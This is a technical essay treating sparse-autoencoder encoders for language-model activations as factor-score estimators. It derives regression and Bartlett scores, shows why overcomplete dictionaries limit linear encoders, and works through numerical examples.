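# Sparse-autoencoder encoders as factor-score estimators

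## What do factor scores and sparse-autoencoder activations have in common?

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many observed variables with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. Peeters (2026) traces it to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who looked for a general intelligence factor behind correlated school test results, in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*. Johnson (2014) describes how researchers still often use it to connect concrete data such as test scores to hypothetical notions such as intelligence, in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*.

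A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few components from a long learned list. Researchers hope that a person can name each component.

Factor analysis and sparse autoencoders both give each case, such as a pupil or a piece of text, one number for each hidden component. Factor analysts call these numbers factor scores, and users of sparse autoencoders call them feature activations. Nobody observes the true values, so the numbers are estimates, and how good they are depends partly on the rule that produces them.

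### The factor model

Suppose a school gives its pupils a battery of p tests. Write one pupil's results as a vector x of p numbers, and rescale every test so that its average over all pupils is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The common factor model is then

x = Df + e.

The vector f holds the pupil's true scores on m factors, such as verbal and numerical ability. The p × m matrix D holds the loadings, and each loading is the weight of one factor in one test. The vector e holds whatever the factors leave unexplained, such as a lucky guess or a skill that only one test requires. Factor analysts call its entries unique factors.

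A test of arithmetic word problems might have loadings of 0.5 on the verbal factor and 0.6 on the numerical one. A pupil who is 1.2 standard deviations above average in verbal ability and 0.4 below average in numerical ability has an expected result of 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36. If she gets 0.50, her unique factor on this test is 0.14. Another pupil, with average verbal ability and numerical ability 0.6 standard deviations above average, also has an expected result of 0.36. Psychologists cannot tell the two pupils apart from this test alone, so they use a battery of tests that weight the abilities differently.

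The loadings describe the tests and are the same for every pupil, while each pupil has their own scores. With 12 tests, two factors and 500 pupils, there are 24 loadings and 1,000 scores. Each new pupil adds two scores and no loadings.

An analyst can estimate the loadings without knowing anybody's scores. In the standard version of the model, which Peeters sets out, f and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, f with covariance matrix Φ and e with covariance matrix Ψ. The correlation matrix of the tests must then equal

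Σ = DΦDᵀ + Ψ,

where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns exchanged. No individual f appears in this equation. The analyst fits D, Φ and Ψ to the observed correlations and only afterwards needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns one pupil's x into an estimate f̂. The two classic rules, regression scores and Bartlett scores, both multiply x by a fixed matrix.

Fitting the model does not fully determine D. If the factors are uncorrelated and normal, an analyst can rotate them into a different set with the same likelihood, as *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) explains. Analysts remove this freedom with extra restrictions, such as setting some loadings to zero. This problem concerns the loadings and arises before anyone scores a pupil.

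### The sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token by a list of numbers called an activation vector. *RAVEL* (2024), for example, uses activation vectors from Llama2-7B, which have 4,096 entries. A single entry often responds to several unrelated properties of the text. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activation vectors, and call a property that has its own direction a feature.

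*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) states the underlying assumption that there are m ground-truth features, each with its own vector, and that a typical activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of these vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) starts from the same sum and uses sparse dictionary learning to look for the unknown features. If the columns of D are the feature vectors, f contains the weights and e is the approximation error, then the activation vector is again x = Df + e.

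The features outnumber the dimensions. A space of p dimensions has room for only p mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, use this to support the superposition hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent many features in overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *RAVEL* uses 16,384 features for its 4,096 dimensions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million for the activation vectors of GPT-4.

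The autoencoder itself consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f̂ = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df̂ + c

W is a matrix with m rows and p columns, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder is linear, and the columns of its matrix D are the learned dictionary. Each unit of the autoencoder, or latent, has a row of W as its encoder direction, a column of D as its decoder direction, and an estimated activation for every input. In the literature, "activation" refers to both the network's vector x and the value of a single latent.

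Three choices of σ are common. Each acts on the pre-activations, the entries of Wx + b:

- ReLU keeps the positive entries and sets the others to zero.
- TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps an entry if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent, and otherwise sets it to zero.

For pre-activations of 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 1.1, ReLU returns 3.0, 0.4, 0 and 1.1. TopK with K = 1 returns 3.0 and three zeros. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 for every latent returns 3.0, 0, 0 and 1.1.

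TopK alone can keep a negative entry when fewer than K entries are positive. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of physical AI systems, prevents this by applying ReLU first, then keeping the top 64 of 2,048 features. BatchTopK, one of the variants in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so an average of K features are active per input, but a single input can have more or fewer.

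Training adjusts W, b, D and c together to minimise a loss. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the basic form as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f̂‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the estimated activations, weighted by the constant λ. For their own JumpReLU autoencoders, He and colleagues penalise the number of non-zero activations instead. As *Position* (2025) notes, TopK needs no penalty because the function itself limits how many latents are active.

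Sparse coding is the older technique that does the same job without an encoder. Given a dictionary D, it finds for each x the vector f that minimises

‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

usually in many small steps, and starts again for the next x. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the autoencoder's training objective has the same form. What differs is the way to f̂. Sparse coding solves an optimization for every input, whereas a trained autoencoder needs one multiplication by W and one pass through σ. Statisticians call this amortized inference, since all inputs share the cost of learning a single rule.

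### The correspondences

Setting the two models side by side gives the following pairs.

| Symbol | Factor analysis | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| x | One person's test results | The network's activation vector for one input |
| D | Loadings | Decoder columns |
| f | True factor scores | True feature activations |
| f̂ | Estimated factor scores | Estimated activations of the latents |
| e | Unique factors | Reconstruction residual (roughly) |
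| W | Scoring rule | Encoder, together with b and σ |

The match between unique factors and residual is only rough because the unique factors are x − Df, with the true scores, while the residual contains the estimated ones. Leaving the constant c aside, a line of algebra gives

x − Df̂ = e + D(f − f̂).

An autoencoder's residual therefore mixes noise with the encoder's errors. The same happens in factor analysis, where Peeters defines the estimated unique factors as x − Df̂ and shows that their covariance matrix differs from Ψ when f̂ contains regression scores. A small residual also doesn't guarantee accurate activations, since errors in several entries of f̂ can cancel when D multiplies them.

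An encoder corresponds to a scoring rule in practice as well as in form, because a researcher can replace either one without changing the decoder or the loadings. A psychometrician can compute both regression scores and Bartlett scores from the same loadings. Similarly, O'Neill and colleagues describe inference-time optimization, which keeps an autoencoder's trained decoder but replaces the encoder with sparse coding to find the activations.

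*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls the pre-activation a "score" and proposes a new way to compute it. An ordinary encoder takes the inner product of x with each encoder direction, so a longer x gets larger values. The new score starts from the cosine of the angle between x and the encoder direction, which does not depend on the length of x. The method lets training restore some dependence on length because the pure cosine version collapsed in practice.

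Scores and activations come in different units. Doubling a column of D and halving the matching entry of f leaves Df unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes this freedom for sparse autoencoders. Each field therefore needs a convention for scale. Factor analysts usually give every factor a standard deviation of 1 and read a score as the number of standard deviations from the average person. Autoencoder researchers often give every decoder column a length of 1, so an activation of 3 adds a vector of length 3 in that column's direction. O'Neill and colleagues do this because training could otherwise lower the sparsity penalty just by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations.

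### Where the two models differ

Factor analysis reduces the number of variables, and Peeters assumes fewer than half as many factors as tests (m < p/2). The autoencoder in *RAVEL* has four times as many features as dimensions. When m exceeds p, the equation x = Df has infinitely many solutions f if it has any, even when D is known exactly and there is no noise, so scoring requires a criterion besides fit to choose among them.

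Sparse-autoencoder activations are mostly zero and usually non-negative, whereas in a normal factor model half of all pupils have a negative score on any given factor and almost none score exactly zero. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) classes a latent as "dense" once it is active on more than a tenth of inputs. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to compare language models, explains that negative values are ruled out because features should be additive.

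An encoder therefore has to determine which features are active (the support) and how strongly, whereas a factor score gives only the strength. The penalised factor methods that Peeters discusses are sparse in a different sense from sparse autoencoders. They produce sparse *loadings*, a D with many zeros, while in a sparse autoencoder the zeros are in f̂.

The factor model also models noise explicitly, which the autoencoder does not. In the test battery, with uncorrelated factors, verbal and numerical ability together explain 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61 of the variance in word problems, and the remaining 0.39 is the entry for that test in Ψ. A scoring rule can use these entries to give precise tests more weight than noisy ones. The autoencoder's squared error counts an error of a given size the same in every coordinate. That would be right if all coordinates had equal noise, but the method does not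 include this as an explicit assumption or estimate the noise.

Researchers also partly choose the sparsity. For example, He and colleagues trained autoencoders with target averages of 80 and 160 active latents. Computing a regression or Bartlett score for an autoencoder requires adding a noise distribution, because the autoencoder does not specify one.

### Has anyone made the connection already?

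Peeters comes close to this comparison, writing that the factor model "can be conceived as a linear autoencoder" and treating it as a minimal model for studying larger generative networks. If the encoder and decoder are both linear and training only minimises reconstruction error, the solution is principal component analysis, as *Position* notes. Principal component analysis summarises all the variance in the tests, including the part unique to each, whereas the factor model sets the unique part aside in Ψ. Peeters's linear autoencoder therefore includes a noise model. (Peeters also uses "decoder" for the step from x to f, which sparse-autoencoder researchers call the encoder.) The paper's discussion of AI concerns variational autoencoders, a different family that gives the latents a probability distribution.

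Searches of arXiv and the web found no work that applies factor-score theory to the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, but they were not exhaustive and such work may well exist. The closest psychometric work they found is *Sparse Factor Autoencoders for Item Response Theory*, which learns a linear map from test responses to abilities, partly to score students who were not in the training data. Amortized encoders have the same advantage over sparse coding when scoring new data.

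Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, dispute that the method finds a unique set of features, which is an objection about D. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* raises an objection about f̂, arguing that a single fixed dictionary can explain the same activation vector in several ways, with equal sparsity and equal reconstruction error. This sounds much like what psychometricians call factor-score indeterminacy, where different sets of scores fit the same loadings and data equally well, but the paper's argument doesn't use factor-score theory.

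## How do regression and Bartlett scores estimate a factor?

Regression and Bartlett scores differ only in the matrix W in f̂ = Wx. The regression score has the smallest average squared error over the whole group of pupils. The Bartlett score is correct on average among pupils with any given true score. If the tests contain noise, no linear rule has both properties.

The derivations below assume that the analyst knows D, Φ and Ψ, and that the columns of D are linearly independent, which requires at least as many tests as factors. In a small example, four tests measure one ability, each with a loading of 0.7 and therefore a unique variance of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. One pupil's results are 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.7.

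### The regression score

The regression score goes back to L. L. Thurstone, who published it in 1935, and to Godfrey Thomson, who wanted better ways to select children for secondary school. It is named after the regression used to predict an outcome, such as success in an occupation, from test results. This prediction requires the correlations among the tests and the correlation of each test with the outcome. Thomson's *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951) replaces the outcome with the factor. Nobody can measure the factor, but the fitted model gives its correlations with the tests.

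The aim is to choose W so that the expected squared error, E‖f − Wx‖², is as small as possible. At the minimum, the error f − Wx must be uncorrelated with every test. If it still correlated with one of them, adding a small multiple of that test's result to the estimate would reduce the error. So

E[(f − Wx)xᵀ] = 0, which gives W = E[fxᵀ] E[xxᵀ]⁻¹.

Since e is uncorrelated with f, the model implies E[fxᵀ] = ΦDᵀ, and E[xxᵀ] is the correlation matrix Σ. The regression score is therefore

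f̂_R = ΦDᵀ(DΦDᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹x.

The matrix ΦDᵀ contains the covariances between factors and tests. The inverse corrects for overlap among the tests, so two tests of nearly the same thing don't count twice.

This argument uses only means and covariances, so f̂_R is the best *linear* estimate whatever the distribution of the scores. If f and e are normal, it is also the posterior mean, the average true score of all pupils with exactly these test results. To see this, multiply the density of f by the density of x given f. The product is largest where

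(x − Df)ᵀΨ⁻¹(x − Df) + fᵀΦ⁻¹f

is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f̂_R = (Φ⁻¹ + J)⁻¹DᵀΨ⁻¹x, with J = DᵀΨ⁻¹D.

The peak of a normal distribution is also its mean. Peeters describes this version as equivalent to the earlier formula but easier to compute. Because Ψ is usually diagonal, it replaces the inverse of a full p × p matrix with inverses of m × m matrices.

Like the sparse-coding objective, the expression to be minimised adds a penalty on large scores to a measure of misfit. Sparse coding penalises absolute values, whereas the regression score uses a squared penalty, which shrinks scores but almost never makes them exactly zero. Under normality, no nonlinear rule has a smaller mean squared error than f̂_R. But sparse activations are far from normal, so a nonlinear encoder can in principle have a smaller error than the best linear one.

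The covariance matrix of the regression score's errors is (Φ⁻¹ + J)⁻¹. Since every factor has a variance of 1, the determinacy of factor k, its squared correlation with its regression score, is

ρₖ = 1 − [(Φ⁻¹ + J)⁻¹]ₖₖ = [ΦDᵀΣ⁻¹DΦ]ₖₖ.

Some authors, including Beauducel, Hilger and Weide (2025), use "determinacy" for the correlation rather than its square, which gives higher figures. They would report a squared correlation of 0.79 as 0.89.

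### The Bartlett score

The statistician M. S. Bartlett treated a pupil's f as a fixed unknown quantity and made no use of how abilities are spread over the population. His score, from 1937, minimises only the misfit:

(x − Df)ᵀΨ⁻¹(x − Df).

With a diagonal Ψ, this is the sum over tests of the squared difference between actual and expected result, divided by that test's unique variance. A noisy test therefore counts for less. Setting the derivative to zero gives

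f̂_B = (DᵀΨ⁻¹D)⁻¹DᵀΨ⁻¹x = J⁻¹DᵀΨ⁻¹x.

Bartlett scores are weighted least-squares estimates, or generalised least-squares estimates when the error covariance Ψ has off-diagonal entries. *Large factor model estimation by nuclear norm plus l₁ norm penalization* (2021) describes Bartlett scores as generalised least-squares estimates and regression scores as estimates of a conditional expectation.

Substituting x = Df + e shows what the rule does to the true score:

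f̂_B = f + J⁻¹DᵀΨ⁻¹e.

Bartlett's score equals the true score plus an error that comes only from the unique factors. This holds because WD = I, which *A Schmid-Leiman based transformation resulting in perfect inter-correlations* (2015) gives as the condition for a conditionally unbiased score. Many matrices satisfy this condition, but Bartlett's W has the smallest error variance. Any other can be written as W + C, where CD = 0. The cross terms between W and C then vanish, so the error covariance is J⁻¹ + CΨCᵀ, which is never smaller than J⁻¹.

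Thomson said the two methods differ in what they assume about whatever the tests do not reveal. The regression method assumes the pupil is average in all of it. Bartlett's method chooses the unique-factor values, in standard units, that have the smallest sum of squares while still accounting for the pupil's results. Thomson thought the regression assumption was more likely, because most people are near the average. *The origin of factor scores*, a historical paper, sides with Thomson, arguing that his approach was broadly right despite inadequate tools and concepts.

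The Bartlett formula does not contain Φ, which can be a practical advantage. *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter* (2025) points out that regression weights would require the factor variance, which its procedure is still estimating when it must compute the scores. Because Φ is absent, a Bartlett score also does not depend on the comparison group, as long as the loadings and unique variances stay the same.

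### Four tests of one ability

With a single factor, J is just a number, the sum of squared loadings divided by unique variances. In the example it is

J = 4 × 0.49 / 0.51 = 3.84.

The determinacy is then

ρ = J / (1 + J) = 3.84 / 4.84 = 0.79.

Song and Hong (2026) state this formula in *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables*. Thomson's earlier book has the same formula, with S in place of J.

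The Bartlett score turns out to be the average of the four results divided by 0.7. The pupil with an average of 0.7 gets a Bartlett score of 1.0. The regression formula has 1 + J in the denominator where Bartlett's has J, so for every pupil

f̂_R = ρ f̂_B,

and this pupil's regression score is 0.79. In a group with the same mean but half the variance in ability, the regression score would fall to 0.66, while the Bartlett score would still be 1.0.

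The mean squared error of the regression score is 1/(1 + J) = 1 − ρ = 0.21. For the Bartlett score it is 1/J = 1/ρ − 1 = 0.26. Both errors depend on the number of tests, as these values for further tests of the same quality show:

| Tests | Determinacy | Error of regression score | Error of Bartlett score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

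With one test, the Bartlett score has a larger error than giving every pupil a score of zero, which has an error of 1. This happens whenever determinacy is below one half. Keeping the score unbiased adds a lot of error when the tests provide little information about the factor. With many tests, the choice between regression and Bartlett scores hardly matters, and Thomson noted that the two agree in the limit of infinitely many tests.

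In this example, the Bartlett score reconstructs the pupil's test results better than the regression score does, although Bartlett scores estimate ability less accurately over the whole group. Multiplying the pupil's Bartlett score by the loading gives an expected result of 0.70 on every test, and the squared differences from the actual results add up to 0.58. The regression score gives an expected result of 0.56 and a sum of 0.66. When the tests are equally noisy, the Bartlett score always minimises this sum.

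Real tests seldom have equal loadings. Thomson's own example has loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which give S = 7.56 and a determinacy of 0.88. The best test contributes 4.26 to S, more than the other three together. Its regression weight is 0.55, five times that of the weakest test, although its loading is only one and a half times as large. Adding up the four results, as researchers often do, would give a squared correlation with the factor of 0.84. If the loadings and unique variances were equal, the sum would correlate with the factor as well as the regression and Bartlett scores do, since both would be multiples of it.

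### Two kinds of unbiasedness

Take all pupils in the four-test example whose true score is 2. Their Bartlett scores average 2, but their regression scores average only 1.59, because the regression score pulls every estimate toward the group average of zero. Song and Hong write the regression score for one factor as

f̂_R = ρf + √(ρ(1 − ρ)) ε,

where ε is standard normal noise independent of f. Averaging over the noise leaves ρf. Judged by pupils with a known true score, then, the Bartlett score is unbiased and the regression score is too small.

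We can instead group the pupils by their results. Pupils whose four results average 1.4 all have a Bartlett score of 2.0 and a regression score of 1.59. Under normality, their true scores average 1.59. Some are pupils of ability 2.5 who did worse than expected, but more are pupils of ability 1.5 who did better than expected, because there are more pupils of ability 1.5. Within this group, the regression score is unbiased and the Bartlett score is too large on average.

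The Bartlett score satisfies E[f̂_B | f] = f, and the regression score satisfies E[f | f̂_R] = f̂_R. A psychologist assessing one pupil knows the estimate but not the true score, which favours the regression score. The Bartlett score suits someone concerned that the regression score systematically underestimates very able pupils.

This second point has some force. For a pupil with true score f, the expected squared error of the regression score in the example is

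0.164 + 0.043f²,

where the first term is noise and the second is the squared bias. The Bartlett error is 0.260 for everybody. For an average pupil the regression score is clearly better, but at f = 2 its expected squared error is 0.33. The two errors are equal about 1.5 standard deviations from the average. In a normal population, 13% of pupils lie further out than that, and for all of them Bartlett's is the more accurate rule.

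The property E[f̂_B | f] = f holds for any distribution of f, as long as the noise has mean zero at every value of f. The corresponding property of the regression score, E[f | f̂_R] = f̂_R, can fail when the variables aren't normal. The best-fitting straight line for predicting f from f̂_R still has a slope of 1, but the average of f at each value of f̂_R may not lie on that line, and it generally won't if the activations are usually exactly zero.

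### What a correlation can detect

With one factor, f̂_R = ρ f̂_B, so the two scores correlate perfectly. Thomson remarked that they rank candidates in the same order and that Bartlett's only spreads them out more. In the example, both correlate 0.89 with the true score. Beauducel, Harms and Hilger (2016) prove in *Reliability estimates for three factor score predictors* that the two scores are also equally reliable. A score's reliability here is its correlation with the same score computed from an equivalent set of tests.

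Correlations, rankings and other measures that ignore scale therefore cannot distinguish regression scores from Bartlett scores. The two do differ on measures that depend on the units of the factor. True scores have a variance of 1, regression scores 0.79 and Bartlett scores 1.26, and the mean squared errors also differ. Likewise, if a sparse autoencoder's encoder made all of a latent's activations 20% too small, their correlation with any label would not change.

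### Several factors

With more than one factor, the relation between the scores becomes

f̂_R = (Φ⁻¹ + J)⁻¹J f̂_B.

The matrix in front of f̂_B usually has off-diagonal entries, so the regression score of one factor includes evidence about the others. Suppose four tests measure only verbal ability and four others only numerical ability, all with loadings of 0.7 and uncorrelated noise, and the two abilities correlate 0.5. The formula gives

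verbal regression score = 0.755 × verbal Bartlett score + 0.097 × numerical Bartlett score.

Suppose two pupils have identical verbal results and a verbal Bartlett score of 1.0, but one has a numerical Bartlett score of 1.0 and the other −1.0. Their verbal regression scores are 0.85 and 0.66, respectively.

The difference is justified for prediction, because pupils who are good with numbers tend to be good with words. Using this correlation reduces the mean squared error of the verbal score from 0.206 to 0.196. The numerical score matters more when there is less direct evidence of verbal ability. With only one verbal test left, the weight on the verbal Bartlett score falls to 0.44 and the weight on the numerical one rises to 0.22.

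Regression scores can mix abilities they are supposed to measure separately. Among pupils with average verbal ability and a true numerical ability score of 2, the verbal regression score averages 0.19, while the Bartlett score averages zero. Beauducel and Hilger (2020), in *Score Predictor Factor Analysis as model for the identification of single-item indicators*, compare conditional unbiasedness to discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure not pick up things it was not meant to measure.

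If a test loads on two uncorrelated factors, J has off-diagonal entries and the regression scores mix those factors too. In one of Thomson's examples, four tests measure three uncorrelated factors, and the regression scores for two of the factors have a correlation of 0.35. Bartlett scores of uncorrelated factors can also correlate, because the same noise enters both. But each of these Bartlett scores is uncorrelated with the *true* scores of the other factors, which is not guaranteed for regression scores.

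Determinacy can also differ widely between factors in the same battery. In another of Thomson's examples, four tests measure two factors, one with a determinacy of 0.75 and the other with a determinacy of 0.16.

The two rules can now produce scores that correlate differently with the true factor, though the difference is sometimes small. In the eight-test example, the correlation with true verbal ability is 0.896 for the regression score and 0.891 for the Bartlett score. No linear score can correlate more highly with the factor than the regression score does. The full set of regression scores still contains the same information as the full set of Bartlett scores. Both sets are invertible transformations of the m numbers DᵀΨ⁻¹x, so an analyst who knows D, Φ and Ψ can convert either set into the other.

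A third family of scores has the same covariance matrix as the factors, Φ, and so preserves their correlations. T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin proposed such scores in 1956 for uncorrelated factors, and Roderick McDonald and others extended them to correlated ones. Oklahoma State University's *How are factor score estimates computed?* notes, however, that Anderson–Rubin scores do not maximise determinacy. With one factor, such a score is the Bartlett score rescaled to a variance of 1. In the four-test example, its mean squared error is 0.22, between those of the regression and Bartlett scores.

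## What can an encoder estimate when there are more features than dimensions?

The school example had at least as many tests as factors, but a sparse autoencoder has more features (m) than dimensions (p). The regression score still exists in that case, but no linear score can be correct on average for every feature, which rules out the Bartlett score. Linear scores also become poor estimates, so an encoder has to exploit sparsity to do better.

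### Why only the regression score survives

The regression formula inverts the p × p matrix DΦDᵀ + Ψ, which has an inverse as long as every coordinate of x contains some noise, however many columns D has. The Bartlett formula inverts the m × m matrix J = DᵀΨ⁻¹D. The rank of J is at most p, so J has no inverse when m exceeds p. The second version of the regression formula also contains J, but it adds Φ⁻¹ before inverting, and the sum is invertible.

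Bartlett's criterion fails because it looks only at misfit, and with m > p infinitely many sets of scores fit x equally well.

When there are more features (m) than dimensions (p), no other linear rule can replace Bartlett's as an unbiased estimator. Unbiased scores require WD to equal the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m, but WD has rank at most p. Sparsity doesn't remove this limit for a linear encoder. Even if only one feature were ever active at a time, unbiased scores when feature 1 is active would require the first column of WD to be (1, 0, …, 0). The same argument applies to every other feature and its column, so WD would still have to equal the identity.

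When the dictionary is overcomplete, an encoder usually cannot give an unbiased estimate of even a single feature k. It would need a row w with w·d_k = 1 and w·d_j = 0 for every other feature j, where d_k is the k-th column of D. Such a row exists only if d_k lies outside the span of the other columns, and those columns usually span the whole space.

The regression score survives because it relies on Φ, and this dependence never goes away. In the school example, each additional test made Φ matter less. With m > p, it still matters when there is no noise whatsoever, and the regression score becomes

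f̂_R = ΦDᵀ(DΦDᵀ)⁻¹x,

provided the columns of D span the space. Of all the solutions of x = Df, this is the one with the smallest fᵀΦ⁻¹f. More precise measurements of x cannot correct a wrong Φ.

### If the support is known

Suppose we know which s features are active for one input, and collect their columns in a smaller matrix D_S. If these columns are linearly independent, which requires s ≤ p, then

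f̂_S = (D_SᵀΨ⁻¹D_S)⁻¹D_SᵀΨ⁻¹x

is a Bartlett score again, for a factor model with only s factors. If the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in all coordinates, it is ordinary least squares.

The estimates are unbiased only if the support is right. If S leaves out an active feature j, the estimates of the others are off by

(D_SᵀΨ⁻¹D_S)⁻¹D_SᵀΨ⁻¹d_j f_j,

and this error does not average out over the noise. Including an inactive feature is less harmful. Its estimate averages zero, and the only cost is some extra variance in the others.

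Finding the support, the set of active latents, is the hard part. O'Neill and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,896 latents on the 768-dimensional activation vectors of GPT-2 Small, and about 36 latents were active on average. There are more than 10¹¹⁰ ways to choose 36 latents out of 16,896, which is too many to run least squares on each and compare the fits.

### A ceiling for linear encoders

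How well can a linear encoder do without knowing the support? Take uncorrelated features with a variance of 1 each, no noise, and a dictionary whose columns span the space. Then Φ = I and Σ = DDᵀ, and the determinacy of feature k is

ρₖ = d_kᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹d_k.

These numbers are the diagonal entries of Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹D, so they add up to its trace. A trace stays the same when the first factor of a product moves to the end, which gives

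Σₖ ρₖ = tr[Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹D] = tr[(DDᵀ)⁻¹DDᵀ] = tr[I] = p,

since the last identity matrix is p × p. The average determinacy is therefore exactly p/m.

This result holds whatever the directions of the columns, so a different dictionary can make one feature more determinate only by making others less determinate. No choice of W does better either, because no linear score correlates more highly with a feature than its regression score does.

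For the GPT-2 autoencoder, the ceiling on the average squared correlation is 768/16,896 = 1/22, or a correlation of about 0.21 between a typical feature and its best linear estimate. With the dimensions used in *RAVEL*, the ceiling is 1/4. Noise lowers these figures. Unequal variances shift determinacy towards the features that vary most but leave the average squared correlation at p/m. Only correlation between features can raise the average above the ceiling, because the regression score can then use evidence about one feature to estimate another. If all features were perfectly correlated, a single number would determine them all.

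The ceiling applies to pre-activations, before the nonlinear function σ. Sparsity can make σ very effective. Suppose the 16,896 columns are random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, and exactly 22 features are active at a time, each with a strength of 1. If W = Dᵀ, the pre-activation of feature k is

d_k·x = f_k + Σ_{j≠k} (d_k·d_j) f_j.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls the sum on the right interference from other features. The inner product of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.036 here, and the sum of 22 such terms has a standard deviation of 0.17. Pre-activations are therefore around 0 for inactive features and around 1 for active ones, give or take 0.17.

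The squared correlation between a feature and its pre-activation is still only 1/23, because the feature is off for almost all inputs and interference changes the pre-activation even then. Suppose instead that the latent outputs 1 if its pre-activation exceeds 0.6 and 0 otherwise. On average, this rule misses fewer than one of the 22 active features and wrongly marks about three of the 16,874 inactive ones as active. The squared correlation between the feature and the latent's output rises to 0.86.

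The example is favourable because all active features are equally strong. A feature with a strength of 0.3 would be lost in the interference. Some methods do better than a fixed threshold. O'Neill and colleagues cite a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It guarantees recovery of K active features out of m, under conditions on the dictionary, once p exceeds a constant times K log(m/K). For K = 36 and m = 16,896, K log(m/K) is about 220, well below p = 768, but whether the guarantee applies also depends on the constant.

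### Three directions in a plane

The smallest overcomplete dictionary of any interest has three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The inner product of any two of the three feature directions is −1/2, and all three directions add up to zero. O'Neill and colleagues also use three sources in two dimensions, with at most two sources active, to illustrate the limits of an ordinary encoder.

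A natural choice of encoder is W = Dᵀ, with no bias and a ReLU. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) likewise project x on each latent's own decoder column before applying a gain and thresholds in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. If only the first feature is active, with f = (1, 0, 0), then x = d₁. The pre-activations are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the ReLU returns (1, 0, 0), which equals f.

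If the first two features are active, with f = (1, 1, 0), then x = d₁ + d₂. Each active feature has a pre-activation of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the other contributes −0.5, and the third has −1. ReLU returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the correct support but half the correct strengths. Doubling W would correct these strengths, but the encoder would then return (2, 0, 0) for f = (1, 0, 0).

When active features have unequal strengths, the encoder can also fail to recover the support. For f = (1, 0.4, 0), the second pre-activation is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so ReLU sets it to zero and the estimate is (0.8, 0, 0).

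Least squares on the right support gives the correct answer every time. For f = (1, 1, 0) and support {1, 2},

D_SᵀD_S = [1, −0.5; −0.5, 1], with inverse [4/3, 2/3; 2/3, 4/3],

where semicolons separate the rows. Multiplying this inverse by the two pre-activations (0.5, 0.5) gives (1, 1).

For this dictionary, a rule that compares the latents can recover every non-negative code with at least one zero, without being given the support. It subtracts the smallest of the three pre-activations from all three, then multiplies the results by 2/3. For f = (1, 1, 0), the pre-activations 0.5, 0.5 and −1 become 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and then 1, 1 and 0. So x contains enough information to recover these codes, but a ReLU applied to each latent separately cannot recover them all.

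The rule also works only if the features are non-negative. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same x, since d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. A method that allows negative values and selects the sparsest code will choose (0, 0, −1), which has one active feature. Signed codes can save latents, and Wieciech and colleagues designed an autoencoder with signed latents so that one latent can represent both ends of an axis, such as pressure that is too high or too low. When they audited their latents blind, however, the two signs of a latent rarely had identifiable opposite meanings.

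### The posterior mean as a nonlinear regression score

Under normality, the regression score is the posterior mean E[f | x]. For sparse features, the posterior mean still has the smallest mean squared error of any estimator, but it is a nonlinear function of x, while the regression score is restricted to be linear.

Take a single feature that is either 0 or 1 and is active for one input in a hundred. Let y = d·x be the reading along its direction, which has length 1, and let y equal the feature plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Bayes' rule gives

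log-odds of activity = log(0.01/0.99) + (y − 0.5)/0.25².

The posterior mean of a 0/1 feature is its probability of being 1. A reading of 0.5 is equally likely with and without the feature, so the probability stays at its prior value of 0.01. At a reading of 1, the probability is 0.97. Most of the rise is between readings of 0.7 and 0.9, where the probability goes from 0.20 to 0.86.

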